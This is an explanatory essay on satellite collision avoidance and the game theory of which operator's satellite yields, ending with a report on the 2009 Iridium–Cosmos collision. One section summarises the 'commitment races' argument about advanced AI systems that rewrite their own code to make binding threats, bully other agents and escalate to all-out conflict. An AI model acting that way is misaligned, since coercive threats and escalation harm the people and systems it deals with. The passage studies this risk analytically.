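# Who yields when two autonomous agents from different operators face a conflict: the evidence from space traffic

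## How satellites avoid each other, and why nobody decides who moves

Space traffic coordination keeps satellites from hitting one another and debris. D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang (2025), in *Space Safety and Sustainability*, counted more than 42,000 tracked objects larger than ten centimeters orbiting Earth in June 2025, about 12,000 of them working satellites. Most of these satellites fly in low Earth orbit, below about 1,000 kilometers, at more than seven kilometers per second. Debris impacts there typically happen at a relative speed of about 14 kilometers per second. At that speed, a one-centimeter piece of aluminum releases roughly as much energy as a small hand grenade.

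Most tracked objects cannot steer. To avoid a dead rocket stage, a satellite's operator (the company, agency or other body that controls the satellite and answers for what it does) can only move its own satellite, so nobody needs to discuss who yields. But when a conjunction, meaning a predicted close approach, involves two working satellites with thrusters and different owners, either could move. They may collide if neither does, and if both move without telling each other, the two maneuvers can cancel out.

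### From tracking to warning

Satellite operators avoid collisions by using catalogs of tracked objects and predictions of where those objects will be several revolutions later. Ship crews and drivers look out for each other, but line of sight plays no part in avoiding collisions in orbit, as Frandsen (2022) points out in *Getting Right-of-Way Right in Low Earth Orbit*.

The main catalog comes from the US military's Space Surveillance Network, a worldwide set of radars and telescopes. NASA (2026) explains in its handbook for satellite operators that most of these sensors have other duties too, so nobody can simply order an observation from them. Staff sort objects into priority categories and send a list to each sensor, which observes as many of them as it can. The US Space Force uses these observations to compute each object's orbit and predict its future positions. Each predicted position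 comes with a covariance, its stated uncertainty, which grows the further ahead the prediction is.

A catalog of past observations does not show planned maneuvers, so operators supply an ephemeris that includes them, a file of a satellite's predicted positions over the coming hours or days. For low orbits, NASA asks for seven days of predictions, updated at least once a day, or three times a day below 500 kilometers, where air drag is stronger. It also urges operators to make these files public, and finds the objection that they reveal commercial secrets "simply not compelling".

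The next step is screening, which checks a satellite's predicted path against those of other objects to find conjunctions. The software moves an imaginary volume along the path and flags any object that enters it. The US Commerce Department is taking over this work from the military through a civil system called TraCSS. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026) lists the volume's dimensions for catalog predictions between 500 and 750 kilometers up as 0.4 kilometers vertically and 25 kilometers both along and across the track. Each flagged approach produces a standard warning called a conjunction data message, which gives both objects' predicted positions and velocities at closest approach, along with the uncertainties.

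The message contains no instructions. The Space Force squadrons that send it do not judge how dangerous the approach is, so each operator has to do that itself or hire someone who can.

### Collision probability

Operators once judged danger by the predicted miss distance alone. This worked poorly because it ignored uncertainty about the objects' positions. A predicted miss of 500 meters is comfortable if both positions are known to within ten meters, but worrying if they are known only to within a kilometer. Most operators now use the collision probability, which is the chance that the two objects hit each other in a given conjunction. NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) explains the standard calculation step by step.

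Only relative position matters, so the analyst subtracts one predicted position from the other and adds the two covariances together. The two objects' sizes also merge, into a single sphere whose radius is the sum of theirs. Because the satellites pass each other so fast, the calculation treats their paths as straight lines and the uncertainty as fixed during the encounter. The sphere then sweeps out a straight tube, which NASA compares to a soda straw. Viewed end-on, the tube is a circle on a flat plane, and the collision probability is the share of the uncertainty that falls inside the circle:

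$$P_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(2\pi C)}} \iint_A \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{T} C^{-1} r\right) dx\, dy$$

Here *r* is a relative position in the plane, *C* is the two-by-two combined covariance matrix, and *A* is the circle, whose center lies at the miss distance from the origin. The formula assumes that the two satellites' errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the encounter is a single brief event. The last assumption fails for objects that drift alongside each other for long periods, but it holds for most conjunctions in low orbit.

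A small example shows how much depends on the uncertainty. Give each satellite a radius of 5 meters, the TraCSS default for a satellite of unknown size, so that the combined radius *R* is 10 meters. Let the predicted miss distance *d* be 500 meters, and let the combined uncertainty have the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The circle is so small beside σ that the integral reduces to the circle's area times the probability density at its center:

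$$P_c \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\, e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Now keep the miss distance at 500 meters and change only σ.

| Uncertainty σ | Collision probability | Against a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 1.2 in 100,000 | below |
| 500 m | 1.2 in 10,000 | above |
| 200 m | 5.5 in 100,000 | below |
| 100 m | about 2 in 100 million | far below |

The probability peaks at about 1.5 in 10,000, when σ is roughly 354 meters, and falls on both sides. At 100 meters it is low because the operator knows that the satellites will miss. At 2,000 meters the operator knows very little, and the probability is low only because two small objects in a large space seldom meet. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) compares this to two cars in a parking lot. Someone who knows that the cars are at opposite ends can be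 sure they are not side by side. That is still a good bet for someone who knows only that both are somewhere in the lot, but a look could show that the cars are side by side after all.

Some analysts think this ambiguity disqualifies collision probability as a guide to action. Hejduk, Snow and Newman disagree. They argue mainly that a maneuver has its own dangers, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupts the satellite's work, so an operator should need positive evidence before ordering one. On that view, a probability that is low only because little is known is still no reason to move. This position is defensible for a single operator choosing how much risk to accept, but it helps less when two operators hold different tracking data on the same pair of satellites. One may compute a probability above its maneuver threshold (the collision probability above which an operator chooses to move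 its satellite) while the other computes one below its own. Frandsen notes that the two may then disagree about whether a traffic encounter is happening at all.

### Why operators wait

A typical conjunction goes through the rows of the table in order, from top to bottom. Screening finds it about a week ahead, when the uncertainty is large and the collision probability is low. As new observations come in, the uncertainty shrinks and the probability rises to a peak, then in nearly all cases drops sharply. In practice the rise and fall are uneven, because each new observation also shifts the estimated miss distance. If the two objects were actually going to collide, the probability would keep rising toward one.

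So operators usually benefit from waiting. Under NASA's guidance on avoidance maneuvers, planning begins about three days before closest approach, and operators typically make the final decision between one day and half a day before. This is the decision deadline, the last moment when an operator can still plan and carry out a maneuver. In many conjunctions, the collision risk falls enough between the start of planning and the deadline that the operator can drop the maneuver.

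A later maneuver must change a satellite's speed more to achieve the same safety, so it uses more fuel and disrupts the mission more. A speed change alters the time the satellite takes to circle Earth, so its displacement along the track keeps growing, to roughly three times the speed change multiplied by the time elapsed. A change of one centimeter per second made a day ahead shifts the satellite about 2.6 kilometers by the time of closest approach, while the same change made six hours ahead shifts it about 650 meters.

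Waiting also leaves less time for checking. NASA advises operators to cut the collision probability to about 3 in a million, and to screen the new path before flying it, because a maneuver away from one object can lead toward another. If the screening finds a new conjunction, an operator with three days left can plan a different maneuver. NASA acknowledges that there is no clear rule for when to maneuver, and that the timing often depends on practical matters such as who will be on shift. Operators therefore develop different habits. *Exploring the Impact of Compliance with Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* (Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues) describes some that act several days ahead and others that wait until much closer to the encounter. When a conjunction involves one of each, the early operator has to plan without knowing what the late one will do.

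### The eight-hour cycle

The military screening service runs every eight hours. An ephemeris that misses one run waits for the next, and NASA tells operators to allow up to 16 hours between submitting a plan and carrying it out.

Given that figure, an operator that waits until 12 hours before closest approach to decide to move cannot count on the other operator learning of the plan from routine screening in time. The other operator may still be using an ephemeris that shows the first satellite staying on course, and may choose a maneuver that is safe only if that satellite doesn't move. NASA warns that two such maneuvers could put the satellites on a worse course than if neither had moved. TraCSS now screens about every four hours and answers special requests within minutes, but faster screening helps only if operators submit their plans.

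### What "autonomous" means in orbit

Large constellations have moved much of this work into software. The industry usually calls a satellite autonomous when it plans, decides on and carries out its own maneuvers on board. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and other engineers from NASA, SpaceX and a NASA contractor, argues that this usage is misleading. If a satellite is in near-constant contact with the ground, the computers on board and on the ground can share the same information, so it hardly matters which one does the calculating. In *Automating Maneuvers*, Newman and Hejduk (2024) propose a better test, based on whether the planning uses current information from outside the constellation and whether a human reviews and approves each action. They consider it incompatible with safe operations for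 a fleet to maneuver without using any outside information.

SpaceX's Starlink, the largest constellation, is the standard example. Hejduk and colleagues describe its decision loop as it stood in 2023. About every ten minutes, the software on each satellite recomputes the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours. If the satellite will leave its assigned box in the constellation, or its assigned path while climbing or descending, the software plans a maneuver. It then compares the resulting path with the conjunction data messages stored on board. SpaceX requests screening of an unusually large volume around each satellite, so these messages also cover objects that would matter only after a sizeable maneuver. If the software finds a dangerous conjunction, it alters the path and checks again until the path meets the safety standard, then sends the details to the ground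 at the next reasonable opportunity.

The software may freely revise its maneuver plan only for times more than 12 hours ahead, or 3 hours ahead for satellites that are climbing or descending. Inside that window the plan is locked, and only the collision avoidance part of the system may change it. Other operators can therefore rely on the plan, except when two satellites are in conflict.

The loop works well against debris, and it works against a conventional satellite if the two operators have agreed beforehand who will move and the other satellite keeps to its published path. Hejduk and colleagues judged the problem of two constellations that both decide late "simply not resolvable" with the screening then available, because neither could learn the other's plans in time. Appointing one side to do all the avoiding would not have solved it, because the other side might make a routine orbit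 adjustment at the same moment, unrelated to the conjunction, and steer into the avoiding satellite.

SpaceX has since changed the data its collision-avoidance system uses. *Stargaze*, SpaceX's January 2026 description of its own tracking system, reports that nearly 30,000 star trackers (the cameras satellites use to orient themselves) now also watch for passing objects, new warnings go out within minutes, and SpaceX publishes fresh Starlink ephemerides every hour. SpaceX opened the service to outside operators in August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). The company recounts a conjunction in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and one whose operator did not share its plans. Five hours before closest approach, the other satellite maneuvered, and the expected miss distance dropped from about 9,000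 meters to about 60. The Starlink satellite planned a maneuver to avoid it within an hour of the system detecting the change. SpaceX gives no new values for the ten-minute check, the 48-hour view or the 12-hour lock.

### Two questions and no rule

A conflict between two steerable satellites raises two separate questions: who moves, and in which direction. Suppose satellite A is due to pass 200 meters above satellite B. If A drops by 700 meters, it will pass 500 meters below B. If B drops by 500 meters instead, A will pass 700 meters above it. Either maneuver is safe alone, but if both operators act, the satellites will end up at the same height. If A climbed while B dropped, the gap would grow, though one of the maneuvers would be unnecessary. Both operators can therefore move safely if they have settled on directions. If they have settled on a single mover, its direction matters mainly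 for avoiding other objects.

NASA advises the operators to contact each other, decide together which satellite will maneuver and how, and keep the other satellite on its published path until after the closest approach. D'Amico and colleagues find that this contact often takes place by email.

Operators outside NASA have no duty to follow the advice. According to Borowitz and colleagues (2024), an operator does not have to answer a warning, reply to another operator, or maneuver at any level of risk. There is also no binding right-of-way rule, which would determine which of two parties must move and which may hold its course. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the foundation of space law, makes each state responsible for what its companies do in orbit, but sets up no central authority and no direct means of enforcement. Several groups have drafted voluntary rules.

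Part of the difficulty is that a right-of-way rule decides who bears the burden of moving. Frandsen observes that each maneuver burns fuel, shortens the satellite's life and may interrupt its service, and that yielding may benefit a competitor or a rival state. Newman and Hejduk report that NASA, SpaceX and their partners considered a central system that would order a particular operator to move and reject flight plans that did not comply. They gave the idea up because they could not write rules that produced sensible results in most real situations. Even the widely accepted principle that a satellite passing through a constellation should give way to it had exceptions, which pairs of large operators had negotiated privately and which a central system would have had to track. Europe, Australia, Japan and India are building their own traffic centers, and Newman and Hejduk think it highly unlikely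 that even these would adopt one set of rules, let alone Russia and China.

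## What game theory says about giving way and refusing to

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Moving a satellite to avoid another steerable one is such a choice, because a maneuver that makes sense if the other satellite stays on course may do harm if the other one moves too. Johnson (2014), in *A Game of Chicken in Space*, compared right-of-way in orbit to chicken, the game in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. The comparison is a good start, but it can be more dangerous for two satellites to both swerve than for two cars.

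### What each side stands to lose

Suppose that operators A and B must each choose whether to move their satellite or hold it on its published path, without seeing the other's choice. An operator that moves loses *c* in fuel, staff time and service. Each operator loses *L* in a collision. If both hold, the satellites collide with probability *p*, so each operator expects to lose *pL*. If only one moves, the satellites miss each other, and the operator that moved loses *c* while the other loses nothing. If both move, there is a probability *q* that the two maneuvers cancel out and the satellites collide anyway, so each operator expects to lose *c* + *qL*.

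For illustration, let *p* be 1 in 1,000, *q* 1 in 2,000, *L* $50 million and *c* $1,000. The expected losses are then:

| | B moves | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A moves** | $26,000 each | A $1,000, B nothing |
| **A holds** | A nothing, B $1,000 | $50,000 each |

The game has two good outcomes, in which exactly one satellite moves. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither operator can do better by changing its own choice alone. Each operator prefers the one in which the other moves, but the difference is only $1,000, while the other two outcomes cost each of them tens of thousands. This assumes that *pL* is greater than *c*. If a maneuver cost more than the danger it removed, both operators would hold and there would be no conflict.

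In chicken, a driver who swerves does better if the other driver swerves too. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives an example in which that driver gets 6 points if the other swerves and only 2 if the other drives on. By contrast, a satellite operator that has moved does worse if the other side also maneuvers, by $25,000 in expected losses here. NASA's *A Concept for Civil Space Traffic Management* (2018) lists splitting the burden between two maneuvers as one way to settle a conjunction, but notes that this has more ways to fail and that the operators must plan both maneuvers together.

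### When nothing tells the two sides apart

If A and B are alike in every relevant respect, any argument for A to move is also an argument for B to move. The only equilibrium that treats them the same is a mixed one, in which each moves with some probability.

Call that probability *m*. If A moves, it pays *c* for certain, plus an expected *qL* if B moves as well. If A holds, it loses only when B also holds. A will leave the choice to chance only if the two options cost the same:

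$$c + m\,qL = (1-m)\,pL \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = \frac{pL - c}{(p+q)L}$$

Substituting the satellite costs into the general solution for chicken in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) gives the same formula. With the numbers above, *m* is 49,000 divided by 75,000, or about 65%, and each operator's expected loss is about $17,300.

Exactly one satellite moves in 45% of such conjunctions, both move in 43%, and neither moves in 12%. The chance of a collision falls only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,000, and the two operators together expect to lose nearly $35,000. If they had known beforehand which satellite was to move, its operator would have paid $1,000 and the other nothing.

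Real operators do not choose at random whether to maneuver, and the result does not require them to. In Aumann's interpretation, each player makes a definite choice, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about it. The 65% is then A's estimate of what B will do, when A knows little about B's policy, staffing or tracking data.

How bad the result is depends mostly on *q*:

| Chance *q* that two maneuvers end in collision | Each moves | Each expects to lose | Overall chance of collision |
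|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | $1,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% | $5,500 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 65% | $17,300 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | $25,500 | 1 in 2,000 |

When double maneuvers are harmless, both operators nearly always move, and only one maneuver is wasted. So a rule that set only the direction in which each operator moves would provide most of the safety of a rule about who moves. Without such a rule, *q* is likely to be highest when operators decide too late to see each other's plans.

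### When different thresholds settle the matter

An operator can also ignore the game and treat the other satellite as debris. It then moves whenever *pL* exceeds *c*, that is, whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

This ratio, 1 in 50,000 in the example, is the operator's maneuver threshold. The threshold is lower for an operator with a more valuable satellite or cheaper maneuvers, and higher for one that cares less about its satellite. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes a wide range of risk tolerances among operators.

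That range can resolve a conflict without discussion. Suppose operator A moves its satellite when the collision probability reaches 1 in 100,000, and operator B moves at 1 in 10,000. As new tracking data come in, the probability rises past A's threshold first. A moves and publishes its new path, so the probability never reaches B's threshold. The more cautious operator has yielded without either operator deciding that it should.

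NASA lists this arrangement as an option called "Last-Moment", in which whoever worries first moves first, and comments in the last column of its table, "This really isn't a good idea…" It describes the method as simple and self-enforcing, but says it carries a high likelihood of late or missing maneuvers and encourages irresponsible behavior.

The payoff model supports the objection about incentives. Because the threshold *c*/*L* is a ratio, the operator that moves need not be the one with the lower maneuver cost. Suppose A's satellite is worth $500 million and costs $10,000 to maneuver, while B's is worth $1 million and costs $100. Their thresholds are 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000. At a collision probability of 1 in 20,000, A spends $10,000 on a maneuver that B could have made for $100. B would also gain from announcing a higher threshold, since each increase shifts more of the work to A.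 Both thresholds are too high for everyone else in orbit, because each operator counts only the loss of its own satellite. Two operators with the same *c* and *L* who pooled their losses would move at *c*/(2*L*), and at an even lower probability if they counted the damage from debris.

The arrangement fails when the thresholds are close together, or when one new observation raises the collision probability past both at once. The Carnegie Endowment wants a collision avoidance regime to harmonize risk tolerances, and there are good reasons to do so. But two operators that adopt the same threshold and receive the same data will reach it at the same moment. Harmonizing thresholds without agreeing who moves would remove the difference that has settled many of these cases.

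### How a convention picks the mover

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in his 1969 book *Convention*. One of his examples has the same structure as the satellite problem. When a telephone call drops, both people get a busy signal if they both call back, and they stay disconnected if they both wait. In Oberlin, Ohio, where local calls used to cut off after three minutes, it became the practice for the original caller to call back. People followed this practice without anyone enforcing it, because others did.

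A convention in this sense is a pattern of behavior that each party follows because it expects the others to. Suppose operators come to expect that the satellite with the lower catalog number moves. If A has the lower number, it can move for $1,000 or hold and risk $50,000, since B will also be holding. B can hold at no cost or move needlessly and take on an expected loss of $26,000. Each does best by following the rule, so conventions are attractive in orbit, where no authority enforces traffic rules.

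A catalog number can settle which satellite moves even though it has no bearing on which one should. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker made a similar point about animals in a 1976 paper, *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Two animals disputing a territory may differ in strength or in how much they need it, but they may also differ in something unrelated to either, such as which arrived first. If both can see that difference, evolution can favor letting it decide the contest, because that spares both a fight. In space traffic, a fact like this serves as a tie-breaker, deciding who yields when the main rule treats both parties alike.

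Two results about chicken differ because they make different assumptions about whether players can act according to role. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* reports that the usual evolutionary test, which assumes a single population whose members cannot act according to role, selects the mixed equilibrium. *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) follows two players who each adjust their own behavior, and finds the mixed equilibrium unstable and the two unequal outcomes stable. In the satellite game, if B moves slightly more often than 65% of the time, A does better by moving less, which gives B a reason to move even more. Operators know whose satellite they are facing, so the second result is closer to their situation. If two operators meet often, one could end up always yielding, and that arrangement might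 not be fair or efficient.

Aumann's correlated equilibrium covers conventions that depend on a signal. A random device selects an outcome, and each player sees only the action suggested to it. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring its suggestion when it expects the others to follow theirs. At a traffic light, for example, a driver with a green light goes because the cross street has a red one.

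Two operators could do the same with a random number that both can see. Each would then move half the time and expect to lose $500 per conjunction. Michel and Bertrand, in *Assessment of Inter-Operator Rule-Based Collision Avoidance Operations*, include a purely random procedure among the ways to choose the mover, and note that it needs very little communication. Over many conjunctions it would also share the burden evenly, unlike a rule based on a fixed fact such as a catalog number.

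In ordinary chicken, players can do better by following a signal than by taking turns. In Aumann's example, each player expects 4⅔ points in the mixed equilibrium, but 5 if a device picks "both swerve", "only A swerves" or "only B swerves" with equal probability. A driver told to swerve obeys because it doesn't know whether the other has been told to swerve too. This method doesn't help satellites, because both yielding is one of the outcomes to avoid. The best a signal can do for them is ensure that exactly one moves.

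Which satellite yields matters less than having a rule to decide it. If a maneuver costs A $10,000 and B $100, a coin toss costs almost $5,000 more on average than always sending B. With losses of the size in the example, having no rule costs much more than that.

### What each side has to believe

Aumann's theory assumes common knowledge, for which he cites Lewis. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Operators who coordinate by email will never reach common knowledge, because the sender of the last message can't be sure it arrived.

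In the satellite game, a single message can be enough, without any confirmation. The mixed probability of 65% is also the threshold for deciding what to do. An operator does better to hold if it is more than 65% sure that the other will move, and to move if it is less sure. Suppose A writes to B, "We will move, please hold", and one message in ten goes missing. A moves whether or not the message arrives, and B holds if it receives the message and trusts it. Even if B always moves when it has heard nothing, A's expected loss is $3,500, which is the $1,000 maneuver plus a one-in-ten chance of losing another $25,000.

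Asking the other side to move requires an answer, whereas offering to move requires only one message and some trust. If A asks B to move and hears nothing, B may have missed the message, or B may be preparing a maneuver but its reply went to a spam folder. A cannot tell which, so both moving and staying put are dangerous.

A harder problem arises when operators have different tracking data. Michel and Bertrand write that two operators must reach the same assessment of a conjunction before a rule can assign the maneuver, which requires shared data and the same risk parameters and thresholds. Suppose a rule gives A the right-of-way. A computes a collision probability of 1 in 1,000 and holds its course. B, working from other data, computes 1 in 200,000 and sees no need to move. If A's figure is right, each now faces an expected loss of $50,000. Without the rule, A would have moved at a cost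 of $1,000. A right-of-way rule can therefore make matters worse unless the operator holding the right-of-way can confirm that the other knows it is supposed to move. The Carnegie Endowment describes an actual encounter that China and the United States judged differently.

As a fallback, Michel and Bertrand suggest that an operator unable to share its data should have to give way. This removes the ambiguity only if that operator complies or an authority can hold it liable. They also note that an operator might alter the data it shares to get the ruling it wants, which would make what to report another strategic choice in the game.

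Rational operators need a convention even when their rationality is common knowledge. Aumann's main theorem holds that if players share a prior (the same starting probabilities before any of them receives private information), and it is common knowledge that each maximizes its expected payoff, then their actions form a correlated equilibrium. But the costly mixed equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so rational operators could still end up losing $17,300 each.

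Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption of a shared prior controversial and points out that Aumann's claim depends on it. Nau and McCardle (1990) defend Aumann's conclusion by starting instead from joint coherence, which roughly requires that an outsider can't make a sure profit from the bets the players would accept. They derive a weaker form of the shared-prior assumption as a theorem. For satellites, a shared prior means that operators disagree about probabilities only because they have different observations. That may be true of two operators with separate radars, but if two operators model tracking errors in incompatible ways, sharing observations won't resolve their disagreement.

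Aumann constructs a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, yet both expect to win 3 points because they assign different probabilities to the same events. Something similar could happen in orbit if spacecraft A follows a rulebook that gives A priority and spacecraft B follows one that gives B priority. Both would hold course, each expecting to lose nothing. Newman and Hejduk doubt that regional traffic centers will ever adopt a single set of rules, so this kind of conflict is a practical concern.

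### Binding oneself to hold

A convention gives both operators a reason to play their parts, one giving way and the other not. Commitment lets one operator choose who plays which part. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the idea in the 1950s, and in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* he recalls that it came to him in graduate school. As he put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

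In the game of chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver then knows that only their own car can still swerve. A satellite operator might get the same effect by using up its fuel, or by running software that will not change course within a certain time of closest approach. B sees that A cannot move, so B pays $1,000 to move and A pays nothing. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki (2005) describe commitment as reducing one's own choices, and mention third parties as a way to do this. For example, an operator could sign a contract with a customer that makes any interruption of service ruinously expensive.

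Commitment, properly speaking, means a binding step that the other side can see and believe. If A secretly locks its satellite on course and B still moves 65% of the time, A expects to lose $17,300, the same as before. If B has come to expect A to move, B holds course too, and each loses $50,000. A public boast that A could quietly take back also fails, because B can see it but has no reason to believe it.

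In orbit, B may not learn of A's locked plan for hours because of the gap between screening runs, even if A decided first. Starlink's 12-hour lock, as of 2023, worked as a commitment only to the extent that other operators received and trusted the published ephemeris.

An operator known never to answer messages can gain the same advantage as a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. Others cannot persuade it to move, so they have to move or accept the risk of a collision. The operator does not have to announce anything or break any rule to do this.

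Commitment can also help an operator that is willing to yield. By publishing a firm plan to move, A gives up the chance of paying nothing but avoids the expected loss of $17,300 from leaving the matter open. A can do this alone, as long as B still has time to read the plan. An operator that cannot get the other side to talk can therefore resolve the conflict at low cost, but doing so teaches the other side that not talking works.

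### When both sides bind themselves

If the first side to commit wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, raises this worry about advanced AI systems, though the argument applies to any agents that choose purely by expected consequences. He calls such agents bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to any threat they believe, whatever its history. Whoever commits first can therefore steer whoever commits later. A commitment comes first in this sense if the other agent has *learned about* it by the time it makes its own choice, regardless of when the commitment was actually made.

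The danger is that two agents bind themselves before either learns what the other has done, like two drivers who both throw out their steering wheels. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, in order to deter aggression. They use different formulas for a fair division, so a request that one considers reasonable looks like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, they go to all-out war.

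He answers several objections. A capable agent might foresee this and commit to something more sensible, but he argues that an agent gains by committing early, before it has thought the matter through. All the agents would be better off if they learned more first, but each one gains by going sooner. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he gives two reasons to expect them among machines. A program can bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do, and some AI systems may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. An agent foolish enough to join such a race might also be too foolish to do much harm, but he says we should hope for this and not count on it. He is tentative about the whole argument, describing its claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

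The satellite model allows a rough test of how strong the temptation to commit is. Suppose A can either bind itself to hold now, without knowing whether B is doing the same, or wait and watch. Waiting costs A at most $1,000, as long as A still has time to publish a plan to move. Binding itself costs A nothing if B stays flexible and $50,000 if B has also bound itself. Binding is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that B has done so is below *c*/(*pL*), which is 2%.

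Racing is therefore a bad bet for a single conjunction, because A saves only the cost of one maneuver. Adopting the policy for a thousand conjunctions multiplies the savings and the danger equally, so the 2% limit stays the same. Racing becomes more tempting when yielding is expensive compared with a clash. If giving way cost $25,000, A could accept up to a 50% chance of a clash. This is the main reason for caution in applying the satellite case to other agents, since two AI agents in a dispute over a contract or a scarce resource may have much more to lose by yielding than a satellite operator does.

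The 2% also depends on the assumption that A notices the gamble. An engineer who writes "hold course unless ordered otherwise" into flight software may not think of it as a commitment. If another company's engineer has written the same line, both satellites are committed to holding course, and the gamble is lost before anyone has weighed the risk.

Proposals for ending such races have had limited success. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence, first argued that an agent can escape another's influence by committing before it simulates the other. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument and fell back on a narrower claim, that if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposed method can keep the overlap from causing a disaster. In the satellite game, refusing to look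 before committing is the same blind gamble. It protects A from the other satellite's influence but does nothing to stop both satellites from holding.

A waiting period looks more useful. If a decision to hold became binding only after the next screening run, each operator would learn of a clash while it could still back out. Each might then wait for the other to back out first, so the arrangement would need a tie-breaker. Operators would also need a reason to respect the delay.

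### Programs that read each other

An unconditional commitment not to give way works only if the other side gives way. A conditional commitment, such as "I will follow the rule if you will", could in principle bind both sides at once, but it is difficult to make the condition one that each side can check.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program instead of an action. The programs run on a shared computer and can read one another's text. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in a paper also titled *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and credit Tennenholtz with formalizing it further.

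Tennenholtz starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which two programmers decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own closed while the other's is open. In an ordinary one-time game, both keep it closed. Suppose instead that each player submits a program that compares the text of both programs, cooperates if they are identical, and refuses otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program refuses, and the player who switched does no better than if both had refused. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

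Two identical programs that always act alike would both move or both hold, so a right-of-way rule needs a way to tell them apart. Tennenholtz's general construction lets each program know its player's number, so identical programs can act differently. In a version for satellites, a program facing an identical one would move if its player's number is 1 and hold if it is 2. Facing any other program, it would move with a probability of 65%, which punishes an operator for deviating. The deviating operator expects to lose $17,300 whatever it does, compared with at most $1,000 for following the rule. No other strategy by its opponent could guarantee a larger expected loss.

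The general theorem holds that such programs can sustain any result the players' strategies can produce, provided everyone does at least as well as under the worst punishment. In the satellite game this covers "A always moves" and "B always moves", as well as wasteful arrangements in which each side expects to lose, say, $17,000. Program equilibrium can therefore enforce a convention, but somebody still has to choose one. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, credits Kalai and colleagues with a similar theorem for correlated play, which would let the players use a shared coin toss.

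Identical text is a hard requirement to meet. Two companies that wrote their software separately would have different programs even if both programs obeyed the same rule, and each program would treat the other as a cheat. *Robust program equilibrium* describes Tennenholtz's solution as fragile and unlikely to occur in practice, and proposes a more forgiving program for the prisoner's dilemma. This program cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise simulates how the opponent would play against it and does the same. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

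That remedy does not work for right-of-way, where copying the other side is the mistake to avoid. Reversing it does not help either. The reversed program would move with some small probability and otherwise do the opposite of what its opponent does against it. When two such programs meet, each runs its own chain of simulations, and whether it moves depends on whether that chain happens to have an even or odd number of steps. Each moves about half the time, independently of the other, and the expected loss is about $19,250 apiece, slightly worse than in the mixed equilibrium. Sharing random numbers would make them act alike, which is worse still. The two programs still need some agreed fact that tells them apart.

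Reading a program also takes time. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by allowing only programs without loops, which always finish. Fortnow allows any program but reduces the payoff the longer it runs, which is closer to the situation of an operator who must decide by a deadline.

The larger obstacle for satellites is getting access to the other operator's program. Tennenholtz assumes an agreed programming language and a computer that runs exactly the programs it compares. An operator that received another company's avoidance software would still need evidence that the satellite was running it. An ephemeris shows where A plans to go, and later tracking can show whether A went there. But a conditional commitment works only if B can know what A would do if B refused to cooperate, and an ephemeris does not show that.

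## Case reports: one collision and the close passes since 2009

The first known collision between two satellites happened on February 10, 2009. Nobody knew about the conflict beforehand, whereas game theory assumes that both operators know they have one.

### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, 2009

Iridium 33 belonged to Iridium, an American company that runs a satellite communications network. Cosmos 2251 was a dead Russian communications satellite that could not steer. Shepperd, who was at work at Iridium on the day the two collided, reconstructs the collision from inside the company in *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251*.

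On February 9, Iridium scheduled a routine maneuver to bring Iridium 33 back into line with its neighbors. The satellite fired its thruster twice the next morning, at about 07:10 and 08:00 UTC, and raised its orbit by roughly eight meters. The company had no good way to check the new path. The US government's published orbit data were off by one or two kilometers from the start and came without a covariance. The military kept a far more accurate catalog to itself but did not know about the maneuver, because companies had no channel for reporting one.

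Two hours before the collision, a public forecast based on the rough data predicted a miss of 584 meters. The forecast listed at least one closer approach for an Iridium satellite that week, according to CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009). Iridium 33 stopped transmitting over Siberia at 16:56 UTC. By September 2010, the military had cataloged 1,875 pieces of debris larger than ten centimeters, according to the Secure World Foundation (2012).

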